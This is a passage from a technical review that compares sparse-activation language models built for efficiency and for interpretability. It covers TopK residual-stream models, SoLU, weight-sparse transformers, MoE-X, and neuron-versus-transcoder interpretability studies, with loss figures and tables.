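Lomeli and colleagues found a similar result in an MoE model with eight experts, two of them active per token. The original model's loss was 1.981 nats. Making the neurons within the experts 89% sparse raised it to 2.064. Using one expert per token instead of two raised it to 2.073, even though all of that expert's neurons stayed active.

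Even a comparison between models of the right sizes can be unfair if one has better training settings. *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) reports that the best learning rate and batch size for mixture-of-experts models change with the share of active parameters, across training scales. If the same is true of models with sparse neurons, a team that reuses settings tuned for dense models will overestimate how much sparsity hurts performance.

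MoE sparsity alone doesn't give interpretability researchers the sparse activations they want, because nearly every neuron in an active expert is nonzero if the experts use SiLU. But the comparison at equal active parameters suggests a way to reduce the cost. A developer could keep the number of active neurons constant and add neurons that are usually inactive, rather than switch off more neurons in a layer of fixed width. Sarkar and colleagues show that adding inactive parameters lowers the loss when whole experts switch on and off, but they don't show that it works equally well for single neurons.

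## Models made sparse in order to be interpretable

Interpretability researchers have also trained sparse models. They can put zeros wherever they expect this to make a model easier to interpret, because the zeros don't need to save computation. Some have tried making activations sparse in the residual stream, which the efficiency methods leave dense.

### Keeping 64 entries of the residual stream

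In *TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025), each transformer block except the last two passes only the 64 largest entries of its output vector to the next block. The researchers gradually shrink the other entries to zero over the first 20% of training. They trained sparse and dense models of the same shapes on about 20 billion tokens of educational web text.

| Width | Layers | Dense perplexity | Sparse perplexity | Rise in loss (nats) |
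|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 8 | 14.67 | 16.13 | 0.09 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 12.67 | 15.25 | 0.19 |
| 1,024 | 24 | 11.76 | 14.96 | 0.24 |
| 2,048 | 8 | 11.22 | 12.32 | 0.09 |
| 2,048 | 16 | 9.89 | 11.77 | 0.17 |
| 2,048 | 24 | 9.33 | 11.63 | 0.22 |

The largest sparse model has a higher perplexity (11.63) than a dense model with a third as many layers (11.22). Its extra 0.22 nats of loss are equivalent to training the dense model with 6.6 times less compute by the quick conversion, and to nine or ten times less by the fits with a floor of 1.05 or 1.69 nats.

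The gap also grows with depth. At a width of 2,048, going from 8 to 24 layers lowered the dense model's loss by 0.18 nats but the sparse model's by only 0.06. Large models have many layers, so this suggests the method may scale poorly.

Takahashi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the limit "does not materially degrade" performance, and they describe the largest model's accuracy as within a few points of the dense model's. But its score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 64.1% to 32.6%, and guessing would give about 25%. On HellaSwag it fell from 37.5% to 27.9%, also close to guessing. Scores held up on WinoGrande and OpenBookQA, but the dense model was already near chance on both. The LAMBADA result best supports their conclusion, with accuracy falling only from 38.8% to 35.1%.

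They also argue that extra width can make up for the sparsity. In models with eight layers and 64 active entries, perplexity fell from 16.13 at a width of 1,024 to 12.32 at 2,048 and 10.16 at 4,096, then stopped improving. A sparse model can therefore beat a dense one half as wide, but the dense model was better in every comparison at equal width.

In return, the entries became more selective. Takahashi and colleagues used entropy to measure how evenly each entry's activation is spread over the vocabulary. The entropy was 9.3 to 9.5 in the early layers of the dense models and 6 to 7 throughout the sparse layers. If it was calculated with natural logarithms, a typical entry did the equivalent of responding equally to about 12,000 tokens in the early dense layers and about 670 in the sparse ones. The comparison is imperfect because the formula assumes that average activations aren't negative,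 and a dense residual stream has entries of both signs.

An advantage of sparsity in the residual stream over FFN sparsity is that the same entry can keep its meaning from block to block. Entry 894 in one model came to respond to the word "work" in nearly every layer, and increasing it made the model write about work, though not very coherently.

### Why the residual stream costs more than the hidden layer

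When a neuron in the FFN's hidden layer is zero, it adds nothing to the residual stream for that token, but what earlier blocks wrote there remains. Setting an entry of the residual stream to zero erases everything earlier blocks wrote to it.

Suppose block 3 detects that a text is in French, and block 20 uses this to choose the next word. In an ordinary model, a neuron in block 3 can add this information to the residual stream once, and the stream carries it forward. In a TopK language model, the entry that holds it must be among the 64 largest after every block in between, even if those blocks don't use it. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the residual stream as holding everything the model has computed about a token so far, so a lot of information has to fit into those 64 entries.

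The residual stream also has fewer dimensions to choose from than a feed-forward layer. In Gemma-2 2B, it has 2,304 dimensions, while each feed-forward layer has 9,216 neurons. Engineers can widen a feed-forward layer without changing the rest of the model, but a wider residual stream requires larger matrices in every layer.

A further difficulty is that the individual entries of an ordinary residual stream have no special role. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain in *Softmax Linear Units* that one could rotate the whole vector, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and get the same outputs. A model can therefore store concepts along any directions, and they expected superposition to be stronger in the residual stream than in the hidden layer. TopK removes this freedom by forcing the model to fit its concepts to the individual entries, whereas the hidden layer's activation function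 already treats each neuron separately.

The limit of 64 allows a rough comparison between the two places. T5 came close to its normal accuracy when Li and colleagues let only 64 neurons per feed-forward layer stay active. However, T5 is a different model and was tested on a different task, and Takahashi and colleagues did not try the same limit on the hidden layers of their own models.

Their other experiments suggest that the small number of entries kept explains only part of the rise in perplexity. In the 8-layer model with a width of 1,024, keeping 512 entries instead of 64 only lowered perplexity from 16.13 to 15.81, compared with 14.67 for the dense model. Most of the increase over the dense model was therefore already present at 50% sparsity. One possible reason is that the rule keeps the largest values, not the largest absolute values. If about half the entries are negative, keeping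 the top half discards nearly all of them. Ranking by absolute value might raise perplexity less.

The dense final blocks matter more. Without them, perplexity rose to 19.40, probably because the last vector has to determine the probabilities of all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

### SoLU and the features it may have hidden

The best-known early attempt to build an interpretable language model left the residual stream alone and changed the FFN's activation function. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic replaced GELU with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

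SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

SoLU multiplies each pre-activation in a layer by its softmax share. The shares are positive and add up to 1, with most of the total going to the largest pre-activations, so large values suppress small ones. Pre-activations of 4, 1, 4 and 1 become roughly 2, 0, 2 and 0, while four values of 1 shrink to a quarter each. This weakens a feature spread over many neurons but preserves one that a single neuron represents. None of the resulting values is exactly zero, so SoLU has no count of active neurons.

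By itself, SoLU made models perform like ordinary ones that were 30–50% smaller, and the drop in performance was greater for larger models. Elhage and colleagues recovered almost all of the lost performance by following the SoLU with a LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. In models with up to 50 billion parameters, the loss was then usually within 0.01 nats of the baseline.

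To test interpretability, the researchers looked at text on which a neuron fired strongly and judged, without knowing which model the neuron came from, whether a single concept explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of neurons that passed this test rose from about 35% to 60%. In the 64-layer model, it rose only from 33% to 42%.

The LayerNorm makes this result less impressive than it looks. If SoLU shrinks a whole vector tenfold, LayerNorm scales it back up, so a feature spread over many neurons can still affect the output. The researchers interpreted the activations before this rescaling, when such features are very hard to see. In one neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", they found that weak activations were much more often unrelated to those words after the LayerNorm than before it. They suspected that the model was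 using superposition again. They later lost confidence in their test too, because a neuron can have one meaning when it fires strongly and several when it fires weakly.

The 30–50% loss in effective size, measured before the LayerNorm let the model bypass the restriction, is therefore probably more informative about the performance loss from removing superposition. The near-zero loss measured with the LayerNorm is not a good estimate of this.

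### Sparse weights with a mild limit on activations

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI made the connections sparse instead. They trained small transformers on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to only a few entries of the residual stream.

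They also limited activations, but only mildly, by keeping the quarter of entries with the largest absolute values at several places in the model. These places include the hidden layer and the vectors that each layer reads from and adds to the residual stream, but not the residual stream itself. If the feed-forward layers have the usual four neurons per residual-stream dimension, a model with a width of 2,048 can have about 2,000 active neurons per layer.

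Gao and colleagues measured interpretability by the size of a circuit, the smallest part of a model that can still do a task. They used 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they fixed as many parts of the model as possible at their average values and counted the connections that remained. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss. The circuit for closing strings needs two neurons, one attention head and nine connections.

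Models given sparse weights to make them interpretable need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute for training and inference as dense models of similar capability. Much of the difference comes from hardware, because AI chips multiply by scattered zeros as if they were ordinary numbers. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, the chip does 1,000 multiplications for each useful one. Sparse activations don't have this problem to the same degree, so the figure can't be used to estimate how much compute they need.

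In a separate, more relevant experiment, Gao and colleagues held both the total number of weights and the number of nonzero weights constant and varied the activation limit. Making activations sparser improved the combination of loss and circuit size up to a point, then worsened it. They also found that models with sparse weights can have more active neurons before these become polysemantic. A researcher who limits connections as well as activations may therefore not need as few active neurons as Cetin and colleagues' penalised models have.

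Making the weights sparser at a fixed model size raised the loss. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both loss and interpretability. The researchers could not scale the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and their circuits for harder tasks still contained polysemantic neurons. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the approach from circuits to single weights, and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, which isn't true of dense models.

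### Sparse neurons inside experts

In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) observed that an MoE layer is equivalent to one very wide feed-forward layer in which most neurons are switched off. Their model, MoE-X, has eight experts with 2,048 neurons each and uses two experts per token. With GELU, about 4,091 of the 4,096 neurons in those two experts are active. MoE-X reduces the number of active neurons in two ways.

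It replaces GELU with ReLU, which brings the count down to about 313. It also chooses the experts that are likely to have the fewest active neurons. Computing every expert's activations would defeat the purpose of an MoE model, so the router estimates the count by treating an expert's pre-activations as normally distributed:

expected active count = D · Φ(μ/σ)

D is the number of neurons in the expert, Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the pre-activations. The router estimates μ and σ from the token and simple statistics of the expert's weights. If μ is −1.5 and σ is 1, the estimate is about 137 of the expert's 2,048 neurons. This routing lowers the total to about 166, or 1% of the layer's 16,384 neurons.

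Those counts come from models trained to predict the moves in chess games. MoE-X had a loss of 0.211 nats per character, compared with 0.212 for an ordinary MoE model and 0.213 for a dense GELU model with the same number of active parameters. Sparse neurons did not visibly increase the loss, although the dense model had far fewer parameters in total.

Chess is useful for testing interpretability because the position of every piece is known. Yang and colleagues identified neurons that reliably indicated a particular piece on a particular square, reconstructed the board from them, and scored the result from 0 to 1. The dense model scored 0.608, the ordinary MoE model 0.734 and MoE-X 0.840. But Yang and colleagues had started MoE-X from the weights of a trained dense model. When trained from scratch, MoE-X scored 0.657, and extra training raised the dense model's score to 0.674. The benefit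 of the architecture alone is therefore much smaller than the difference between 0.608 and 0.840.

ReLU did not always help. In the dense chess model, it lowered the score slightly, from 0.608 to 0.581, and SoLU scored just 0.343.

On web text, the fairest baseline is again the ordinary MoE model, which has the same size and number of active experts. The smaller MoE-X had a higher perplexity than its baseline (19.42 against 18.36, a rise of 0.06 nats in loss), while the larger one had a lower perplexity (14.78 against 15.43). With these mixed results, it is hard to say whether sparse neurons worsen perplexity. Yang and colleagues emphasise that MoE-X beats GPT-2, but GPT-2 has fewer active parameters (124 million against 180 million in the smaller MoE pair), so that comparison can't isolate the effect of sparsity.

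The MoE-X paper also compares its model with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a trained model's activations as a small number of active features. Inserting one into the smaller GPT-2 raised perplexity from 22.83 to 31.60, a 0.33-nat increase in loss. The smaller MoE-X avoided that increase, and its neurons were about as easy to describe as the autoencoder's features.

### Eight active neurons out of 8,192

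In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) achieved the most extreme FFN sparsity so far. They applied ReLU and then TopK to the hidden layers of a 5-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Their main model has 8,192 neurons per layer and keeps eight active for each token, or 40 in the whole model. Every 1,000 steps, they reset neurons that had almost never fired, and only 3.5% were dead at the end.

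This sparse model had a loss of 1.466 nats, the same as a dense model with 1,024 neurons per layer. It needed eight times as many neurons to do equally well, and therefore many more parameters, but few of those neurons were active at a time.

Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different widths and limits, and fitted their losses with a simple law:

L(M, K) = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

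The main model has 32 neurons per residual-stream dimension (M = 32). Reducing the number of active neurons, K, from 64 to 8 multiplies the loss by 8^0.015, a rise of 3.2%. The model must be about 2.3 times wider to cancel this rise. The researchers take this as a sign that models can be made interpretable without losing performance.

The factor of 2.3 covers only the step from 64 active neurons to 8. The dense comparison implies a total factor of eight, so the step from a dense layer to 64 active neurons contributes another factor of roughly 3.5. The law is also approximate. Its predicted loss of 1.441 for the main model is off by 0.025 nats, which is more than half the effect of reducing K from 64 to 8.

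The sparse model's neurons were much easier to interpret. For 100 random neurons, a language model wrote a description based on the text that activated each neuron most, then used the description to guess which of 20 new passages would activate it. Its guesses were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model and 60.5% for the dense model with the same loss, compared with 50% for random guessing. A dense model as wide as the sparse one reached 66.7%, so width explains only a small part of the improvement.

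Small sets of neurons could also reproduce individual predictions. In 14 of 15 further examples, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to give the correct word at least 95% of its original probability, and the median was 12 neurons. Children's stories require few concepts, though, so a model of ordinary text may need more than eight neurons per layer.

### Experts with only one neuron

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, shrank the experts of an MoE model to one neuron each:

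FFN(x) = Σᵢ gᵢ (uᵢ · x) vᵢ

This is the formula for a gated layer, except that a small routing network computes the gates gᵢ and sets all but eight to zero. The full layer adds several such sums, each with its own neurons. In the largest models, a token uses less than 0.1% of the feed-forward parameters.

With equal training compute, these models had lower perplexity than models with plain GELU or SwiGLU layers. The neurons need no activation function of their own, apparently because choosing which neurons to use makes the layer nonlinear enough. Adding a ReLU raised perplexity from 18.2 to 21.1.

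The result supports the idea of adding inactive neurons instead of switching off existing ones. But the sparse models had many more parameters than the dense ones, and the largest training budget was about 2% of what training one of Cetin and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter models would take by the usual estimate. The evidence on interpretability is also preliminary. In a small model trained on TinyStories, Schug found that similar words, such as names and pronouns, activate similar sets of neurons. This is stronger evidence about groups of neurons than about whether each neuron has a single meaning.

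### Comparison with the efficiency results

The most comparable models from the two kinds of research are the largest TopK language model and Cetin and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model. Both have 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on 20 to 30 billion tokens of educational web text, and their dense baselines have losses of 2.23 and 2.24 nats. Keeping 64 entries of the residual stream added 0.22 nats to the loss, while keeping an average of 29 neurons per feed-forward layer added 0.057. The methods differ in other ways, but the feed-forward model's loss rose only about a quarter as much even though it kept fewer values active, which suggests that the location of the zeros matters more than the number of active values.

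The interpretability models mostly reach low counts of active neurons by adding neurons, so they need extra parameters instead of having higher loss. They show no cost of sparse neurons that the efficiency research had missed. Each cost in the table is relative to the baseline listed beside it.

| Model | What is sparse | Active count | Baseline | Quality cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK language model, Takahashi and colleagues | Residual stream | 64 of 2,048 | Dense, same shape | 0.22 nats |
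| SoLU without LayerNorm, Elhage and colleagues | FFN neurons, without exact zeros | – | GELU, same size | Like a model 30–50% smaller |
| SoLU with LayerNorm, Elhage and colleagues | FFN neurons, without exact zeros | – | GELU, same size | Within about 0.01 nats |
| Weight-sparse transformer, Gao and colleagues | Weights, with a mild limit on activations | 1 in 4 | Dense, similar capability | 100–1,000× the compute |
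| MoE-X on chess, Yang and colleagues | FFN neurons within experts | 166 of 16,384 | Dense, equal active parameters | None visible |
| Sparse Transformer, Korznikov and colleagues | FFN neurons | 8 of 8,192 | Dense, equal loss | 8× the neurons |
| Single-neuron experts, Schug | FFN neurons | 8 in each sum | Dense, equal training compute | None (lower perplexity) |
| Penalised 1.5B model, Cetin and colleagues | FFN neurons | 29 of 5,632 | SiLU, same size | 0.057 nats |
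| Converted 0.81B model, Lomeli and colleagues | FFN neurons | 560 of 5,120 | SiLU, same further training | 0.015 nats |
| Spark Transformer, You and colleagues | FFN neurons and attention | 1,106 of 13,824 | Gemma-2 2B | 0.9% lower benchmark scores |
| Q-Sparse at 50%, Wang and colleagues | Inputs to every weight matrix | Half of each input | Dense, same size | Like a model 1.64× smaller |

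## Whether sparsely active neurons are easier to interpret

In a model with 29 active neurons per layer, a researcher has few neurons to examine for each prediction. That is worth a higher loss only if the researcher can also interpret those neurons, and each one might still respond to several unrelated things. Researchers at Anthropic once expected sparse activations to prevent this, but changed their minds after trying them.

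### Why language-model training rewards shared neurons

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe training models so sparse that only one neuron was active at a time. This rules out superposition, because the model can't spread a feature over several neurons. Individual neurons still responded to more than one feature, which the researchers attributed to the cross-entropy loss.

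A model can have a lower loss when a neuron fires for two features than when it fires for only one of them. Suppose two features are equally common, never occur together, and each predict a different next token, and the model has only one neuron available for them. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model can predict that feature's token with certainty, so its loss there is zero. Suppose its loss on the other feature is 10 nats, which means it gives the correct token a probability of about 0.005%. The summed loss is then 10 nats. If the neuron instead fires for both features, the model can give each token a probability of 50%. Its loss is then ln 2 on each feature, or about 1.4 nats in total.

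Sharing is better here whenever missing a feature raises the loss by more than 1.4 nats, which happens if the model would give the correct token a probability below 25% without that feature.

Bricken and colleagues use a slightly different example, with four features and a neuron that also carries information when it is inactive. If the neuron fires for one feature, the model must choose among the other three when the neuron is inactive, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82 nats. If it fires for two, the model always chooses between two, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

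The same reasoning applies to larger layers. When n equally common features produce the same signal, the model loses ln n nats on each, so the group's total loss is n ln n, which grows faster than the group itself. Suppose a layer has 1,000 features and 100 neurons, one active at a time. If 99 features each have their own neuron and the other 901 share the last one, the average loss is 6.1 nats. Putting ten features on every neuron reduces it to 2.3 nats, but no neuron has a single meaning.

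Squared error doesn't create this preference. If the model is trained to output 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others, a group of n features has a summed squared error of n − 1. Across all groups, the error adds up to the number of features minus the number of groups, however unequal the groups are. In the four-feature example, both arrangements have an average error of 0.5. Many toy models use squared error, so their results may not show the preference.

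The argument also assumes that features outnumber neurons. With 1,000 neurons for 1,000 features, each feature could have its own neuron. This is consistent with the results of Korznikov and colleagues, whose very wide model was much easier to interpret than a dense one. But there may be too many features for any model to give each one its own neuron. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features, and found hundreds for the word "the" alone, such as "the" in physics and "the" in mathematics.

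A neuron shared by those two features would still be easy to describe. Sharing is a problem when the features are unrelated, as in a neuron from the same small ReLU model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture can't make a language model fully monosemantic, but their argument doesn't rule out that such changes could make it much more monosemantic.

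### Toy models with ReLU neurons

In 2022, researchers studied these trade-offs in small networks whose features they knew in advance. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* treats the problem as one of allocation, since a layer that represents one feature more fully has less room for the rest. Elhage and colleagues found that neurons in a toy network with a ReLU hidden layer mostly represented single features when features were common, and became polysemantic as features became rarer. They also found that networks tend to make features overlap if they never occur together. With two such pairs and only two dimensions, the network represented the two features in each pair as opposite directions.

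Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, looked for ways to train networks in which features share neurons less. They generated data with 512 features, about eight present at a time, and compressed each example into 64 numbers. They then trained a network with 1,024 ReLU neurons to recover the features. They called a neuron monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response when they presented the features one by one.

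Networks with the same loss had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons, depending on the learning rate. The network trained with the highest rate gave 503 of the 512 features exactly one monosemantic neuron each. These neurons had negative biases, which keep a neuron silent unless its input is strong. Starting all biases near −1 led to similar solutions at every learning rate. An L1 penalty on activations produced about as many monosemantic neurons, but a weak penalty left more polysemantic ones and a strong penalty hurt performance.

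In this experiment, neurons that were hard to activate tended to have single meanings, without increasing the loss. About 65 neurons stayed polysemantic, and these responded to most of the features. However, the experiment used squared error, which doesn't reward sharing neurons between features the way cross-entropy does, and there were twice as many neurons as features. The result also depended on few features being present at once. When an average example contained about 128 features, almost no neurons were monosemantic.

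### How a sparsity penalty can merge features

A sparsity penalty can also make features share a neuron when there are plenty of neurons. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) calls this incidental polysemanticity because it results from the random starting weights.

In their toy network, each feature begins with small random weights to all the neurons. Let W be the vector of one feature's weights, w one of those weights, and λ the strength of an L1 penalty. Ignoring interference from other features, the size of w changes at a rate proportional to

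(1 − |W|²) |w| − λ

The first part makes a weight grow in proportion to its size, while the penalty subtracts the same amount from every weight. Weights larger than λ / (1 − |W|²) grow and smaller ones shrink. That threshold rises during training until only one weight is left, so the feature ends up on a single neuron.

Two features can end up on the same neuron by chance, with probability 1/m for any given pair in a layer of m neurons. In half of these cases, the two weights have opposite signs, so one feature makes the neuron positive and the other makes it negative. The features then don't interfere, and nothing in training pushes them apart. For n features, this gives about n²/(4m) shared neurons. With 256 features, that is 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256, and still 4 in a layer of 4,096. Experiments with layers of these sizes roughly matched these predictions.

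The calculation assumes that no two features ever occur together, which is only approximately true of text. It also requires neurons whose activations can be positive or negative, so a plain ReLU neuron can't separate two features this way, but a gated neuron can, even with a ReLU gate. Cetin and colleagues' main models have both conditions for this kind of merging, gated ReLU layers and an L1 penalty, but this doesn't show that merging happened.

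*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that what a polysemantic neuron responds to doesn't reveal why it is polysemantic. A neuron with two meanings looks much the same whether the layer had too few neurons to give each feature its own or two features happened to share a neuron at the start of training.

### Small circuits of neurons in an ordinary model

Recent evidence suggests that neurons are easier to interpret than these arguments imply, even in models trained without a sparsity constraint. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, searched Llama 3.1 8B for the neurons that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are". They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the model's preference for the correct verb form, using linear approximations in place of the model's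 nonlinear steps.

They then kept the highest-scoring neurons and fixed all the others at their average values. If m is the model's preference for the correct form, the measure of success is

faithfulness = (m with the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with the full model − m with nothing)

"With nothing" means that every neuron is set to its average. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons gave a faithfulness close to 1. A circuit built from sparse autoencoder features needed about as many units. Neurons had looked much worse in earlier comparisons, partly because those comparisons used the coordinates of the feed-forward layer's output, which have no activation function of their own. Circuits built from these coordinates were about 100 times larger.

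In a harder example, Arora and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned version for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, in groups that included "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron usually made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

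These interventions show that some neurons have understandable effects, but not that each neuron has only one meaning, since each task covers a narrow range of text. They also give little evidence about the 234 neurons that the researchers didn't pick. One neuron in the "say Austin" group had the description "words ending in 'un'", which is a different concept. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Fixing the other neurons at their averages is also a milder change than setting them to zero, because they keep contributing a constant amount.

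### Keeping ten neurons per layer

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the effect of ignoring all but the strongest neurons. They compared the neurons in one layer of Gemma-2 2B with a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder. A transcoder is a separately trained model that imitates one feed-forward layer with many more units, few of them active at a time. Its units are also called features.

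One test, like Korznikov and colleagues', scored how well a language model's description of a neuron predicted when the neuron would be active. Another measured how accurately a simple classifier could detect concepts, such as sentiment, from a few units. One author also reviewed 50 units of each kind without knowing where they came from, looking at each unit's ten strongest examples and counting the units with no clear pattern.

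| Units tested | Description score | Concept detection | Variance explained | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 9,216 neurons | 0.710 | 0.827 | 100% | 36 of 50 |
| Top 10 neurons per token | 0.772 | 0.768 | 16% | 32 of 50 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.782 | 0.846 | 70% | 35 of 50 |
| Transcoder | 0.790 | 0.854 | 64% | 23 of 50 |
| Neurons with random weights | 0.679 | 0.798 | – | – |

Ignoring weak activations made the neurons almost as easy to describe as the autoencoder's features. But it also made them worse at detecting concepts, even compared with neurons that had random weights. The ten neurons explained only 16% of the variance in the layer's output. In Llama 3.1 8B, the description score also rose, from 0.751 to 0.807, while the concept detection score fell from 0.876 to 0.832.

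The description scores are hard to interpret in absolute terms because a model with random weights already scores 0.679. Most of a score of 0.772 therefore doesn't reflect anything the model learned. Ye and colleagues also note that the differences between methods are usually much smaller than the variation across runs and settings. The person who checked the neurons found no clear pattern in most of them, even in the examples that activated them most strongly.

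### Neurons and transcoders compared in more detail

In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, published a broader comparison, using 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They treated each neuron as two units, one for positive and one for negative activations. In a gated layer with a strongly positive gate g, the activation is roughly g times the up-projection u, and

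g · u = ¼ (g + u)² − ¼ (g − u)²

When u is positive and similar in size to g, the first square is larger, so the neuron mainly responds to the sum of its two sets of input weights. When u is negative, it mainly responds to their difference. These two directions are nearly perpendicular, so a neuron's positive and negative activations can have quite different meanings. Splitting the activations by sign also undoes the kind of sharing by opposite signs that Lecomte and colleagues found.

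Shabalin and Piotrowski then kept only the 32, 64 or 128 strongest neurons in each layer. Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons per layer, so this is between 0.3% and 1.3% of them. Without any adjustment, the kept neurons approximated a layer's output less well than the layer's average output would, and the model's predictions changed a lot. That isn't surprising, since Szatkowski and colleagues had to keep about 4,200 neurons per layer in this model to preserve 99% of its accuracy.

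To repair the damage, the researchers trained one linear map per layer and applied it to the output of the remaining neurons. The map is the same for every token, so applying it is equivalent to changing each neuron's output weights but not its input weights. With this correction, the model's predictions were closer to the original's than when transcoders replaced the layers, as measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Transcoders still reproduced the layers' outputs more accurately, which suggests that some of what they reproduce has little effect on the predictions.

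The comparison may favour the neurons, because the researchers trained the correction partly to reduce KL divergence, whereas a transcoder normally learns to reproduce a layer's output. The corrected model could also have a lower KL divergence than a transcoder and still be worse than the original model.

Neurons also did well at detecting concepts. On 113 classification tasks, the researchers chose the single best unit and measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Neurons did better on average in all eight models, by 0.011 to 0.071. In Gemma 3 4B, they averaged 0.854 and the transcoder 0.832. According to the main text, this test used only the strongest neurons, but they are labelled dense in the results table, and the detailed method includes no cut-off. If the test used every activation, some of the success may have come from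 weak ones, which would fit the drop Ye and colleagues saw when they removed weak activations.

The neurons did much worse on narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski picked 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security", and looked for the neuron and the transcoder unit in the first six layers that best detected each phrase. They then checked whether the phrase appeared in the text that activated each of these most strongly. In Gemma 3 4B, the phrase appeared in 75.6% of cases for the transcoder and 0.0% for neurons. Small groups of neurons still detected the phrases with an AUC of about 0.98, so the information was in the model even though no single neuron specialised in it.

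The gap between transcoders and neurons depends on the transcoder. For Qwen3-4B, one transcoder reached 21.7% and another 2.6%, compared with 0.6% for neurons. The best result for neurons was 20.1%, in Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has about 90,000 neurons split among 128 experts, and each token uses eight experts. This is preliminary evidence that adding many rarely used neurons leads to more specialised ones, as the cross-entropy argument predicts.

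### Strong and weak activations of the same neuron

Another test by Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how coherent a neuron's activations are. A language model saw ten passages that activated one unit and ten that activated another, and had to decide which of the two an extra passage activated. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when all the passages came from the units' strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the passages came from the whole range. A neuron's weaker activations seemed to form several coherent groups, each with its own meaning. Elhage and colleagues had run into the same difficulty with their SoLU models.

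The Russian word for "red", for example, activated three polysemantic neurons in one layer of Gemma 3 4B, none of them specific to the colour. Some of the transcoder's features combined two to four neurons and did respond specifically to "red".

Strong activations may not always have a single meaning either. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compared the most active 30% of GPT-2's neurons for two classes of film review and found that more than 60% overlapped, about twice what chance would give. But a neuron that responds to films in general would be active for both classes, so the overlap is weak evidence that these neurons are polysemantic.

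Transcoders rely heavily on single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features have nearly the same input and output weights as one neuron in the original layer. Two-thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, these features accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activations. In a Llama model, removing the features that matched a set of arithmetic neurons reduced addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

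Transcoders were also trained twice from different random starting points. With one training method, most of the features that appeared both times matched single neurons. With another method, about 67,000 features reappeared but only about 13,000 features matched a neuron, so a transcoder can find many stable features that aren't neurons. It is unclear how many of these the original model uses.

### Few direct tests on models trained to be sparse

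The language models in these comparisons use GELU or SiLU, and the researchers made their activations sparse only during analysis. None of the studies covered here of ReLU conversion, squared ReLU or L1-penalised language models tests whether their neurons have fewer meanings. Cetin and colleagues, whose models have the fewest active neurons in these studies, judged them by sparsity, accuracy and speed. Voita and colleagues come closest to such a test. They suggest that neurons in OPT's early layers respond to simple patterns, but they had no comparable GELU model.

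Models built for interpretability provide more direct but mixed evidence. Korznikov and colleagues' gains came from a model with very wide layers and extremely few active neurons. In Yang and colleagues' dense chess model, just replacing GELU with ReLU made the neurons slightly less informative. Sparsity alone is also weak evidence of interpretability, since Li and colleagues' image models became sparse even when trained on random labels.

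Researchers have done little to test whether the sparse models from efficiency research are easier to interpret. A useful experiment would be to train SiLU, ReLU and L1-penalised models of the same size on the same data, draw neurons at random from those that ever fire, and test how coherent their activations are across the whole range, not only the strongest.

It is hard to predict whether sparsely active neurons are easier to interpret. An L1 penalty removes many of the weak activations that make ordinary neurons confusing, so the remaining activations might be more coherent. But the model still needs the information the weak activations carried, and it might store this in other neurons or give the active neurons additional meanings. Squared ReLU leaves many small positive values, so its neurons could be confusing in the same way as GELU neurons, even when most of their activations are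 zero.

### What an active count leaves out

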